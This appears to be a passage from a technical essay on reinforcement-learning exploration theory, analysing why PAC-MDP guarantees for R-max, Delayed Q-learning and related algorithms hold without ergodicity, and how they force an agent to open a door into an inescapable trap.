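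Their theorem begins "Let M be any MDP". With probability at least 1−δ, Delayed Q-learning follows an ε-optimal policy on all but

Õ( SA / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) )

steps, where Õ means that constants and logarithmic factors are left out. The count is Kakade's, so the agent has to be ε-optimal from its current state, and the dependence on the number of states is linear. An agent can therefore learn to behave well, in this sense, with far less information than a full model of the environment contains.

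In the door example, Delayed Q-learning behaves much as R-max does. If the program breaks the initial tie in favor of "door", the agent is in X after one step. If it breaks the tie in favor of "stay", the agent stays m times and then lowers its estimate for staying to 0.5 + 0.99 × 100 + ε₁, which is just over 99.5. The estimate for the door is still 100, so the agent opens the door. The total count is again 1 or at most 390.

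Delayed Q-learning takes much longer than R-max to learn the value of X. Each update lowers an estimate by only about one per cent, because the agent computes the new value from its own inflated estimate for X. With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and the settings used in the proof, m is about 7.7 billion, and each of the two actions needs 568 updates before the estimates stop falling. The agent therefore takes almost nine trillion steps to learn that X is worth next to nothing, and none of those steps counts as a mistake.

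Strehl, Li, Wiewiora and colleagues describe optimism as useful for "safe exploration". They explain that an agent that overestimates an action's value will learn much by taking it, so "safe" here means that the agent doesn't miss anything worth knowing. In the door example, this optimism makes the agent open the door.

### How the bounds came down

In 2009 Strehl and colleagues derived the bounds for R-max and Delayed Q-learning from one general theorem, using discounted rewards and Kakade's count for both. They regard it as an advantage that their results do without mixing times, which may be hard to determine in advance. For R-max the bound is

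Õ( S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) )

and for Delayed Q-learning it is the one above. Neither is better in every case. The bound for Delayed Q-learning is smaller only when S is larger than 1/(ε(1−γ)²), which for ε = 1 and γ = 0.99 means more than 10,000 states. R-max has the smaller bound in environments with fewer states, or when ε is small or γ close to 1.

They also refine both bounds for an agent that starts with an upper limit U(s,a) on the value of each action. The bound for R-max then grows with the number of state-action pairs for which U(s,a) is at least V*(s) − ε. With high probability the agent never tries the other pairs. If R-max started with an upper limit of 40 on the value of opening the door, it would try "stay" m times, learn that staying is worth 50, and never open the door. Without such information every U(s,a) is 1/(1−γ), so every pair counts toward the bound and the result no longer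 rules out trying any of them.

Later work lowered the upper bounds further. Mormax, Szita and Szepesvári's modified R-max, keeps collecting fresh batches of data instead of relying on the first m tries, and updates its model only when the new data would lower a value noticeably. This makes the bound for a model-based algorithm linear in the number of states as well. Lattimore and Hutter credit Peter Auer with a bound that replaces (1−γ)⁶ with (1−γ)⁴, and they prove one with (1−γ)³ if each action has at most two possible next states and the algorithm knows which they are. Without this assumption they keep (1−γ)³ but need another factor of S. They also prove a lower bound for all algorithms, using environments that satisfy the assumption, and it matches their upper bound for that case up to logarithmic factors.

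For the door example, with S = A = 2, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, these formulas give the following upper bounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Ceiling on non-ε-optimal steps | Ceiling for the door example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 40,000 trillion |
| R-max, 2009 analysis | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 8 trillion |
| Mormax | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | 4 trillion |
| Auer's bound | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | 400 million |
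| Lattimore and Hutter's algorithm, at most two next states | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 million |

The bound falls by a factor of ten billion from the top row to the bottom. This helps an agent that can still do well, because it reduces the time the agent may waste, but an agent already in X gains nothing. All five bounds limit the same count, measured against V*(s_t), and a bound of 4 million allows the single counted step into X just as a bound of 40,000 trillion does.

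### The theorems once the agent is in X

The table lists what each theorem requires of an agent that has opened the door, when every action in X earns nothing.

| Theorem | Benchmark | Assumption about the environment | Once the agent is in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3, discounted (Kearns and Singh) | Best value from the state in which the agent halts | Any finite MDP | The agent halts in X with a policy worth 0, which is optimal there |
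| E3, undiscounted (Kearns and Singh) | Best long-run average among policies that mix within T steps | Unichain | The theorem does not apply, because the door example is multichain |
| E3, undiscounted, extended to multichain MDPs (Kearns and Singh) | Best long-run average from a policy's worst start state, among policies that mix within T steps | Any finite MDP | The benchmark is 0, so any behaviour meets it |
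| Original R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz) | The same, against the worst adversary | Any finite game, but mainly of interest for irreducible ones | The benchmark is 0, so any behaviour meets it |
| Modified R-max (Kakade) | Best value from the current state, at every step | Any finite MDP | No further step counts |
| Delayed Q-learning (Strehl, Li, Wiewiora and colleagues) and discounted R-max (Strehl and colleagues) | Best value from the current state, at every step | Any finite MDP | No further step counts |
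| Mormax (Szita and Szepesvári) | Best value from the current state, at every step | Any finite MDP | No further step counts |
| Bound with (1−γ)³ and linear in S (Lattimore and Hutter) | Best value from the current state, at every step | At most two next states per action | No further step counts |

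## Why do the proofs need no way back?

An agent in X can never find out more about s0, yet the theorems that use V*(s_t) still apply to it. The PAC-MDP proofs show that at every step the agent either does nearly as well as it can from its current state or has a reasonable chance of soon trying something unfamiliar. The number of unfamiliar things is finite, so the second case cannot go on for ever. The proofs don't need to show that the agent learns its whole environment, so they don't require it to visit every state again and again, as Watkins's result for Q-learning does.

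Kakade worked out the argument for his modified R-max, and Strehl and colleagues generalized it into a theorem that covers both R-max and Delayed Q-learning. The argument is easier to follow for R-max.

### Known pairs and the modified MDP

At any moment, R-max has a set K of known state-action pairs, the ones it has tried at least m times. The proof compares the real environment with a modified MDP, M_K. In M_K, every known pair has its true reward and transition probabilities, and every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that has no exit and gives a reward of 1 per step. Trying an unknown pair is therefore worth 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

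The agent does not know the true probabilities in M_K, so it plans in an estimated version that replaces them with the frequencies it observed during the m tries of each known pair. It then follows the policy π that is best in that version.

The proofs use two properties, accuracy and optimism. Accuracy means that if m is large enough, then with high probability every stationary policy has nearly the same value in the estimated version of M_K as in M_K itself. Optimism means that no state is worth less in M_K than in the real environment. This holds because a policy earns the same in both until it tries an unknown state-action pair, and from then on it earns the maximum reward in M_K.

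Neither fact depends on the agent being able to return to a state. Accuracy concerns only pairs that have been tried m times. If the agent opens the door once and ends up in X, the pair (s0, door) has been tried once and will never be tried again. It stays unknown, and its value in M_K stays at 100, although its true value is 0. The proof never requires the agent to correct this error.

The m tries of a state-action pair are not quite independent samples, because falling into a trap can prevent the next try. But the result Strehl and Littman proved for such cases still gives the accuracy the proof needs.

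### From the agent's value to V*(s_t)

The core of the proof is a chain of five inequalities that starts with the algorithm's true value at step t and ends with V*(s_t). Let H be a number of steps after which discounted rewards hardly matter, and let P_t be the probability that the agent tries at least one unknown pair within the next H steps. V_K(s) is the value of the policy π in M_K, V̂(s) is the agent's estimate, and adding H in the brackets means only the first H rewards count.

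| Inequality | Reason |
|---|---|
| V^A(c_t) ≥ V^A(c_t, H) | No reward is negative, so leaving out the later ones cannot raise the value |
| V^A(c_t, H) ≥ V_K(s_t, H) − P_t/(1−γ) | The agent follows π and earns what π earns in M_K, unless it tries an unknown pair |
| V_K(s_t, H) ≥ V_K(s_t) − ε/4 | H is long enough |
| V_K(s_t) ≥ V̂(s_t) − ε/4 | Accuracy |
| V̂(s_t) ≥ V*(s_t) − ε/4 | Optimism, less a small planning and estimation error |

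Together they give

V^A(c_t) ≥ V*(s_t) − 3ε/4 − P_t/(1−γ)

The proofs depend mainly on the inequality that contains P_t, and Kakade calls his version the "induced inequality". As long as the agent tries only known pairs, it meets the same rewards and transitions in the real environment as in M_K. If it tries an unknown pair, its future in the real environment may be much worse than in M_K, but the difference is at most 1/(1−γ). Strehl and colleagues allow for twice this loss, because their version of R-max can start from other upper limits on the values.

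Every line contains the current state, either as s_t or as the end of the history c_t. All the values in the chain are expected rewards from s_t onwards. The agent's past matters only because it determines which state the agent is in and which pairs are known. No line includes a state the agent has left or requires that the agent could return to one.

The proofs need no way back because the chain ends with V*(s_t), the value of the agent's current state, which falls together with the agent's estimate. They would need one if the chain ended with V*(s_1), the value of the state where the agent started. Once an agent has opened the door and knows both actions in X, its estimate V̂(X) is 0. The first four inequalities would still be true, but at ε = 1 the last would read 0 ≥ 50 − 0.25, which is false. The proofs would then have to assume that V* cannot fall much along the agent's path.

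### Near-optimal or likely to escape

If P_t is below (ε/4)(1−γ), the last term of the final inequality is smaller than ε/4, so the agent's value is within ε of V*(s_t) and step t does not count as a mistake. If P_t is at or above that threshold, the step may be a mistake, but the agent has at least a (ε/4)(1−γ) chance of trying an unknown pair within H steps. In the door example, with ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, H is about 600 and the threshold is 0.0025, so an agent that is not near-optimal has at least a 1 in 400 chance of trying an unknown pair in the next 600 steps.

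Strehl and colleagues call it an "escape event" when an agent tries an unknown pair, because the agent leaves the set of known pairs. An agent trapped in X has an escape event every time it tries an action there that it has tried fewer than m times, even though it never leaves X.

R-max follows a single policy π, and the inequality guarantees that π is good for either exploring or exploiting, so R-max does not have to decide between them. E3 switches between an exploring policy and an exploiting policy. Kakade explains in a footnote that this makes his guarantee harder to prove for E3, because E3's value is not directly tied to the value of either policy. R-max has the same value as π until an escape.

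In the door example, the inequality is uninformative at first. At the first step no pair is known, so M_K gives s0 the value 100, and P_t is 1 because any action is an escape. The lower bound on the agent's value is then 100 − 100 minus the small errors, which is at most 0. The calculation is the same in X while either of the two actions is unknown. The proof therefore treats these steps in X as possible mistakes, although none of them is a mistake, since V*(X) is 0.

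Once the agent has tried both actions m times, everything it can reach is known. X now has its true value of 0 in M_K, and P_t is also 0, so by the inequality the agent is near-optimal from this step on. The door is still unknown and has the value 100 in the agent's model, but this doesn't affect any value in X because no policy leads from X to s0.

The size of the unexplored part makes no difference to the proof. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms with four actions in each, and the agent's first action drops it into a cellar with no exit, where it also has four actions. After 4m more steps it knows the cellar, and P_t is 0 from then on. The agent knows only four of the 4,004 state-action pairs, about 0.1 per cent, but it counts as exploiting in the proof for the rest of the run.

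P_t can also be 0 when the agent could leave but has no reason to. For example, R-max stays in s0 when it starts with an upper limit of 40 on the value of the door. This agent is in the best state of the environment and the agent in X is in the worst, but the proof handles both in the same way, because in each case no further escape will happen and the policy is the best one from the current state.

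### Counting the escapes

It remains to show that steps with a high P_t cannot go on forever. Every escape adds one try to a state-action pair with fewer than m tries. There are S × A pairs, so a run can have at most S × A × m escapes. Kakade gets this limit from the pigeonhole principle.

The proof needs no way back because it uses S × A × m only as an upper limit on escapes. An agent would have to keep returning to every state to use up all of them, but the proof does not require that. Kakade notes that learning every pair "does not necessarily occur". In the door example the limit is 4m. An agent that opens the door at once makes one escape in s0 and 2m in X, and never makes the other 2m − 1. A trap can therefore make the bound easier to meet, because it cuts off pairs that the agent would otherwise have to learn about.

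The last step turns the limit on escapes into a limit on time steps. Strehl and colleagues treat a step with a high P_t as the toss of a weighted coin, which lands heads if an escape follows within H steps. Tosses less than H steps apart overlap, but among N such steps there are at least N/H that don't. With a chance of one in 400 per toss, 400 tosses produce one escape on average, and they take up to 400 × 600 = 240,000 steps. To get k escapes with probability 1−δ takes a number of tosses proportional to 400k, multiplied by a factor of ln(1/δ). Since the total number of escapes is at most S × A × m, the number of steps with a high P_t is, apart from constants and that logarithm, at most

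S × A × m × 240,000

For the door example, this comes to nearly a million steps for each unit of m. The theorem's m is also very large, on the order of S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), and multiplying everything out gives the trillions of steps in the R-max bound. The bound is loose partly because the proof assumes that every unknown pair could be as hard to reach as the threshold allows.

The coins may come up heads too rarely, and the agent's estimates may be inaccurate. Each has probability at most δ, so the theorem holds with probability at least 1−2δ. Using δ/2 in place of δ from the start gives the usual 1−δ.

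The proof does not require the agent to keep tossing. If P_t drops to 0 and stays there, no more escapes occur, but every step is near-optimal, so there are no more mistakes to bound. If P_t rises again after a billion steps, the unused escapes are still available. This happens in the earlier variant, where X leads to a third state, Y, with a one-in-a-billion chance per step. In X, P_t is about 600 billionths, far below the threshold, so the agent is near-optimal. When it reaches Y, where it knows nothing, P_t jumps to 1, and its mistakes there count toward the same total.

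### The same argument without a model

Delayed Q-learning has no estimated transition probabilities, so it cannot have known pairs in the sense of R-max. Strehl and Li and their co-authors define K differently. A pair belongs to K if its estimate is consistent with the estimates for the states it leads to. More exactly, the estimate may exceed

R(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · V̂(s′)

by at most 3ε₁, where ε₁ is the small constant that also governs the updates. This formula contains the true rewards and probabilities, so the agent cannot compute K. Only the proof uses it. In M_K, pairs in K behave as in the real environment, and every other pair is worth whatever the agent currently estimates.

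The estimates start at the highest possible value, and the bonus of ε₁ in each update keeps them optimistic. If all the estimates were high enough before an update and m is large enough, the average over m tries is very unlikely to fall more than ε₁ below the true value. The bonus makes up for a shortfall of that size, so the new estimate is high enough too.

The proof then bounds the number of successful updates. Each one lowers an estimate by at least ε₁, and no estimate can fall below 0 because no reward is negative, so each pair can have at most 1/(ε₁(1−γ)) successful updates. In the door example, the earlier settings give ε₁ = 1/300, which allows 30,000 successful updates per pair and 120,000 in total.

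An escape now means trying a pair outside K, one whose estimate is clearly too high given the other estimates. If the agent tries such a pair 2m more times, one of those tries will, with high probability, produce a successful update. The factor of 2 is needed because the current batch of m tries may have begun while the pair was still in K, before some other estimate fell. That batch may fail to produce an update, but the next one will succeed. The number of escapes is therefore at most 2m times the number of possible updates.

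The rest of the proof is the same as for R-max, with one change. An update can alter the agent's behaviour even when it concerns a pair in K, so P_t becomes the probability that the agent either escapes or makes a successful update within H steps. There is a fixed limit on how many times each can happen, so the coin argument still applies.

Again, nothing requires the agent to finish a batch. If it leaves a state for good halfway through one, the update never happens, so it cannot go wrong.

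In the door example, an agent that opens the door at once enters X with only one try in the door's batch. In X it makes 1,136 of the 120,000 successful updates the proof allows. The estimates for X then settle at about 0.66, close enough to the true value of 0 that no further update succeeds. P_t is 0 from then on, while the estimate for the door stays at 100.

### Do the guarantees assume ergodicity?

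Moldovan and Abbeel make the opposite claim. They write that existing reinforcement learning algorithms have strong exploration guarantees but "tend to rely on an ergodicity assumption", by which they mean that the MDP is communicating. They add that authors present this as "a harmless technical assumption", that it rarely holds in interesting practical problems, and that without it the guarantees "cease to hold". The work they cite on provably efficient exploration includes the papers on E3 and R-max and Strehl and Littman's 2005 paper on interval estimation.

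This confuses the claim that the theorems are true only in ergodic environments with the claim that they imply good performance over the whole run only in ergodic environments.

The claim about truth is correct for E3 in its original undiscounted form, which Kearns and Singh proved for unichain MDPs. Kakade says that the original guarantee "made ergodicity assumptions" and contrasts it with his own. But even E3's unichain condition differs from the condition Moldovan and Abbeel define. The machine that always breaks eventually is unichain but not communicating, while the two rooms joined by an open door are communicating but not unichain.

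The claim is false for the count of non-ε-optimal steps. The proof does not use ergodicity, and the theorems for R-max and Delayed Q-learning cover any finite MDP. Strehl and colleagues note that the 2005 analysis of interval estimation uses the same definition of sample complexity, so at least one of the papers that Moldovan and Abbeel cite has a guarantee that holds in an environment full of traps. The original R-max theorem also holds there, but its benchmark may drop to the value of the worst trap.

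The claim about performance is correct, and the chain of inequalities shows why. To conclude anything about V*(s_1) from V*(s_t), one has to know that the agent's prospects have not fallen much since the start. Suppose some policy takes the agent from s_t back to s_1 in D steps on average. The agent could follow it and then behave optimally, so

V*(s_t) ≥ γ^D · V*(s_1)

If X had an exit that led back to s0 in ten steps, V*(X) would be at least 45.2 instead of 0. This lower bound would fall to 18.3 if the exit took 100 steps, and to almost nothing if it took 1,000. Ergodicity in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense ensures that D is finite but not that it is small.

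In a communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. An agent that is near-optimal at almost every step will come close to that average in a long run, provided γ is close enough to 1 to make the way back from a bad state worth taking. Otherwise the agent may stay where it is and still be near-optimal by its discounted standard.

Moldovan and Abbeel mainly care whether an agent sees its whole environment, and their own algorithm, which restricts the agent to policies from which it can probably return, continues until nothing is left to explore. In their experiments on small grid worlds, an adapted version of R-max got stuck before it had seen the entire map, in one case on its third move. This is a failure if the aim is to explore the map, but it does not contradict the PAC-MDP theorem, because a stuck agent soon knows every pair it can still reach, and P_t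 falls to 0. Their practical warning is sound, since a guarantee that still holds after a helicopter has crashed is of little use to its owner. But it would be more accurate to say that without ergodicity the theorems remain true and no longer imply what people want from them.

### QR-Max

The argument is still in use. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, a paper from December 2025, introduced QR-Max, an algorithm that learns tasks in which the reward depends on what the agent has done before, such as delivering a letter and a coffee to an office after collecting them in a given order. The paper represents progress through the task with a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed number of stages as the agent visits certain places. The agent's full state is its position and the current stage.

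R-max could run on these combined states directly, but it would have to learn the effects of each movement again at every stage. QR-Max learns them once and keeps separate counts for the automaton. A position and an action become known after m_E tries, and a stage and a next position after m_Q. The number of escapes is therefore at most

U = S × A × m_E + S × Q × m_Q

where Q is the number of stages. In the paper's experiments m_E is 39, and m_Q is 1 because the automaton is deterministic. On a map of 225 squares with four actions and, say, five stages, U is 36,225, while R-max on the combined states would need up to 175,500 tries. The experiments show a similar gain. On a map of 100 squares, QR-Max needed about 14,500 steps on average to find a policy as good as the optimal one, and R-max needed about 49,800.

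Apart from this new total, the proof is the one from 2009. It refers to "the standard R-Max escape-event argument". If the policy is not ε-optimal, the agent must reach something unknown within H steps with probability at least ε(1−γ)/(2R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward. The proof assigns each escape to the first unknown item the agent reaches. There are at most U assignments, so the number of steps that are not ε-optimal is at most proportional to U × H divided by that probability, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem does not assume that the environment is ergodic or that the time to get from one state to another is bounded.

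In this setting, a trap can come from the task itself. For example, an agent may be able to walk between any two rooms of an office, but delivering the coffee before the letter moves the automaton to a stage from which no reward is possible. The agent can still reach every room, but it can't return to the earlier stage of the task. It would satisfy the theorem just as the agent in X does, and the bound's allowance for mistakes in the stages it can no longer reach would go unused.

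The experiments do not test this case, because the program resets the environment at the end of every episode. The agent always gets another attempt, even after it hits an obstacle, which loses it 100 points and ends the episode. The published algorithm includes these resets, but the proof does not use them.

The paper does add an assumption when it extends QR-Max to continuous positions. The algorithm groups these positions into buckets and treats each bucket as a single state. For the theorem to hold, positions in the same bucket must lie close together, and rewards and transitions must change only gradually from one position to the next. Otherwise, the agent could not safely apply what it learned at one position to others in the bucket. The assumption does not require that the agent can return to any position.

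## Can an agent meet the guarantee without entering the trap?

R-max, E3 and Delayed Q-learning all open the door because they are built to try whatever they have not tried. In the door example, no algorithm, however cautious, can leave the door shut and still satisfy a PAC-MDP theorem. The guarantee has to hold in every MDP of a given size, and in one of those MDPs opening the door is the right choice.

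### Two MDPs that differ only behind the door

The bad MDP is the original door example, in which X earns nothing. The good MDP has the same states and actions, and the same rewards in s0, but every action in X earns 1. At γ = 0.99, V*(X) is then 100 and V*(s0) is 0.99 × 100 = 99. Staying in s0 for ever is still worth 50, which is 49 less than V*(s0).

Until it opens the door, an agent sees the state s0 and a reward of 0.5 at every step in both MDPs, so it cannot tell which one it is in. At each step, an algorithm therefore opens the door with the same probability in both.

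### Why the agent must open the door

Suppose an agent in the good MDP is going to stay k more times and then open the door. Its value is

V^A = 50 + 49 × 0.99^k

The agent's value in s0 is 99 if it opens the door now, 98.02 if it stays twice before opening it, and 97.54 if it stays three times. With ε = 1 the agent needs a value of at least 98, so a step in s0 is near-optimal only if the agent opens the door at that step or within the next two.

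Suppose the algorithm is deterministic, and let B be its bound on the number of non-ε-optimal steps. The MDP is also deterministic, so only one run is possible, and a guarantee that holds with probability 1−δ must hold on that run. Number the steps from 0. If the agent opens the door at step n, then steps 0 to n − 3 are all mistakes. There are n − 2 of these, which cannot exceed B, so the agent opens the door by step B + 2. In the bad MDP the agent sees the same history up to then, so it opens the door at the same step and never earns anything again.

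The argument needs one more step for a randomized algorithm, because an agent could repeatedly have a substantial chance of opening the door and, by luck, never open it. If a step in s0 is near-optimal, the agent must have at least a 31 per cent chance of opening the door at that step or within the next two, since otherwise its expected value would be below 98. The chance that the door is still shut after 20 such steps, spaced at least three apart, is below one in a thousand, and it goes to zero as the number of such steps grows. So an agent that never opens the door has, with probability 1, only finitely many near-optimal steps and infinitely many mistakes. A PAC-MDP algorithm may exceed its bound with probability at most δ, so it must open the door with probability at least 1−δ in the good MDP, and therefore also in the bad one. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of runs in the bad MDP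 end in X.

The bound B acts as a deadline for trying the door, so a tighter bound gives the agent less time. At one step per second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the deadline comes after more than 250,000 years under the 2009 bound for R-max and after 46 days under the tightest of the bounds compared earlier.

At ε = 1, the argument works whenever staying earns less than 0.98 per step, because the optimal value in the good MDP is then more than 1 above the value of staying. It also applies to each untried action separately. If s0 had ten doors and the agent had found that nine led back to s0 with no reward, the tenth could still lead to a reward of 1 forever, so the agent would have to open it too. An MDP can give any action any outcome, so the outcomes of the other nine are no evidence about the tenth.

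The older theorems have the same consequence. In the good MDP, the policy "door" has a long-run average of 1 from both states, so the worst-start-state benchmark in the original R-max theorem is 1. An agent that always stays averages 0.5, which is too low to satisfy the theorem for any ε below 0.25. Under the discounted theorem for E3, the agent may halt in s0 only with a policy that is near-optimal there. An agent that has not opened the door must output the same policy in both MDPs, and no policy has a value of at least 98 in the good one and at least 49 in the bad one. E3 must therefore open the door with probability at least 1−2δ.

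### What happens with the start state as the standard

Judging the agent by V*(s0), the value of its starting state, would make the fall count. No choice of standard, however, removes the dilemma that Plaut and colleagues describe, in which the agent cannot neglect an untried action because it may lead to paradise and cannot risk it because it may lead to disaster.

The size of the dilemma can be calculated. Let w be the expected value of 0.99 to the power of the opening time, with w = 0 for an agent that never opens the door and w = 1 for one that opens it on its first step. Because the agent's behaviour before the door is the same in both MDPs, w is the same too. Measured from the start,

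loss in the bad MDP = 50w

loss in the good MDP = 49(1 − w)

Lowering one loss raises the other. They are equal at w = 49/99, where both are about 24.7, so every algorithm loses at least that much in one of the two MDPs. A start-state guarantee therefore cannot have a tolerance below about 24.7, where the largest possible value is 100.

| Behaviour in s0 | Loss in the bad MDP | Loss in the good MDP | Finite count in both? |
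|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door at once | 50 | 0 | Yes |
| Stay 70 times, then open it | 24.7 | 24.8 | Yes |
| Open it on the first step with probability 0.495, otherwise never | 24.7 | 24.7 | Not with high probability |
| Never open it | 0 | 49 | No |

Raising γ toward 1 does not help, because the fraction of reward lost approaches a quarter. At γ = 0.999, every algorithm loses about 250 of a possible 1,000 in discounted reward in one of the MDPs. Without discounting, an agent that runs for T steps loses at least T/4 in one of them.

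Keeping Kakade's count and changing only the standard also fails. Suppose a theorem guaranteed that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent's value would be at least V*(s0) − ε at all but B steps. In the good MDP, the agent would have to open the door with probability at least 1−δ, for the reason already given. In the bad MDP, every step after the opening would be a failure, so it could open the door with probability at most δ. Both conditions can hold only if δ is at least one half, and a guarantee that may fail with probability one half is of little use.

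### Brafman and Tennenholtz's defence

Brafman and Tennenholtz defend their worst-start-state standard with an example. An agent starts in a state s where the best action is a and every other action leads to a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, the agent cannot know that a is good until it has tried the other actions in s and compared the results. It can therefore learn to behave near-optimally in s only if it can visit s often enough to find out what each action does. A finite environment will have some states that the agent can visit that often, and it can learn to behave near-optimally in those.

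They are right about what an agent can achieve. By the calculation above, an agent that has to allow for both MDPs cannot come within 24.7 of the optimal value from the start in both. To do better, it needs knowledge that rules out one of the MDPs or makes it unlikely. Without such knowledge, no agent can meet a standard set by the optimal value of its first state.

An agent that meets the lower standard doesn't necessarily behave well. The defence relies on the claim that the agent has to try the door, which doesn't follow from the fact that it cannot know that staying is best. After a few stays, the agent in s0 knows that staying earns 0.5, and it can go on earning 0.5 indefinitely without finding out what the door does. It needs to compare the door with staying only if it has to be near-optimal in every MDP, as the guarantee requires.

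The restriction to states that the agent can revisit has a similar gap. An agent can revisit s0 any number of times as long as it leaves the door shut. It loses the ability to return only when it opens the door, the one action it knows nothing about. The standard then excludes s0 because of a choice the agent made to meet the standard.

The guarantee covers s0 in the good MDP, and an agent can meet it there only by opening the door in the bad MDP as well. The standard was lowered so that an agent would not be blamed for an unlucky guess, but the resulting guarantee requires the agent to guess, so a designer cannot make it avoid the door out of caution without giving up the guarantee.

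If staying earns 0.5 per step, opening the door is defensible, since the agent stands to gain 49 or lose 50. Suppose instead that staying earns 0.97 per step, which makes staying for ever worth 97. The door is worth 99 in the good MDP, a gain of 2, and nothing in the bad one, a loss of 97. Opening it then has the higher expected value only if the agent is more than about 98 per cent sure of being in the good MDP. Measured from the start, an agent that never opens the door does as well as possible in the bad MDP and falls only 2 short of the best in the good one. At ε = 1 a PAC-MDP algorithm must still open the door, because a permanent shortfall of 2 counts as a mistake at every step, whereas a single loss of 97 adds at most a few hundred steps to the count.

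### Heaven and hell

The same difficulty appeared outside finite MDPs, in Marcus Hutter's work on agents meant to learn in any computable environment. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives a counterexample to the idea that a single policy could collect nearly as much reward as the best policy for each environment. The counterexample has two environments and two possible outputs, 0 and 1. In one environment, a first output of 1 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and a first output of 0 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the outputs are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in may choose either output, and its choice leads to hell in one of the two environments.

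*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a doctoral thesis, restates the example in terms of regret. After m steps the regret is 0 in one environment and m in the other. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both. The thesis concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time.

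Hutter's example needs only two deterministic environments, with no discount factor or tolerance, and the agent may know exactly what both are like. Its conclusion is weaker than that of the door proof, however. An agent in Hutter's example has to gamble on its first step under any standard, and with luck it gets to heaven and stays there. The agent at the door has a safe alternative with a reward of 0.5 forever, but the PAC-MDP requirement rules it out. The door proof therefore makes an extra assumption about the agent, that it must satisfy the same theorem in both MDPs.

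After finding that no policy does well in both environments, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* proposes comparing the agent with the best decision on the history that the agent itself has produced, as Kakade would three years later. The wrong turn into hell then counts as one wrong decision, not as the loss of all future reward. Hutter calls this "fairer", since one shouldn't blame somebody too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information. An agent would then be called asymptotically optimal if the share of its wrong decisions went to zero. Like Strehl and Littman's similar point about arbitrary first choices, this excuses an agent that fell into the trap but doesn't address whether it should have entered.

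*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* uses a pair of MDPs that lies between Hutter's pair and the mirrored door. In the first MDP, action a earns 1 forever and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that begins with the right action already earns the maximum, so it can meet any guarantee without trying the other one. The paper adds that algorithms with sublinear regret for sufficiently general classes of environments, where the regret takes earlier mistakes as given, eventually enter every trap they encounter. It attributes this to a phase of random exploration, such as taking a random action from time to time. Randomness isn't needed, though, because R-max opens the door by calculation and never acts at random except perhaps to break ties.

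One can avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The 2016 thesis defines a recoverability assumption, which compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst policy up to some time and then switches to the best. The difference between their expected future rewards from that time on must go to zero as the switch comes later. In the bad MDP, the difference stays at 50. According to *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), with a constant discount factor the assumption requires the environment to allow faster and faster recovery as time goes on, which excludes even some environments in which the agent can always find a way back. Finite ergodic MDPs are an easier case. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that for this class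 there are policies whose average value converges to the optimum in every member, which is not true of all classes of environments.

### Agents that try everything

Some agents are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, which means roughly that in every environment of a class, their value approaches the best still possible from where they are. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, noted that an agent that walks into an inescapable hell would count as optimal by this definition. They wrote that the problem "seems to be an unavoidable consequence" of learning in non-ergodic environments, and extended the remark to PAC algorithms for finite MDPs. They did not prove the remark, but the mirrored door provides a proof for the PAC-MDP case.

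Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much stronger result for agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including ones that have infinitely many states or change their rules over time. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, the probability is 1 that it either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

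The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, which the paper calls "No Heaven", is that the agent's value there does not approach the maximum. Without this assumption, an agent that already earned the largest possible reward at nearly every step could stop exploring, because no other environment could offer more. The door example satisfies the assumption because staying earns only half the maximum.

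The proof generalizes the mirrored door, which is the case n = 1 below. Suppose an agent tries some course of action n − 1 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. Consider an invented environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has tried that course of action n times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history is the same in both. In the invented environment, one more try at any of those later opportunities would have brought the maximum reward from then on. The agent keeps falling short of that by a fixed amount, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every course of action infinitely often wherever it keeps getting the chance. If each try has probability at least p > 0 of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving j tries is at most (1 − p)^j, which goes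 to zero as j grows.

The two results differ because they cover different classes of environments. A finite MDP has fixed probabilities, so a PAC-MDP agent can stop trying an action once it has tried it often enough. If the risky door only sometimes leads to X, R-max stops after m uses and may survive. A computable environment may change its rules after the hundredth use, or the millionth, so no number of tries is enough for an asymptotically optimal agent, and it falls through with probability 1. It also lacks the tolerance ε that can protect a PAC-MDP agent. If staying earned 0.995 per step, a PAC-MDP agent with ε = 1 could stay in s0 forever, because no MDP could offer it more than another 0.5 in value. An asymptotically optimal agent would still have to open the door. Unlike a PAC-MDP bound, however, the theorem for asymptotically optimal agents sets no deadline.

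Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for agents that are asymptotically optimal only on average over time. It covers dangers that remain accessible in a positive share of all steps, so it may not cover a danger that comes up more and more rarely.

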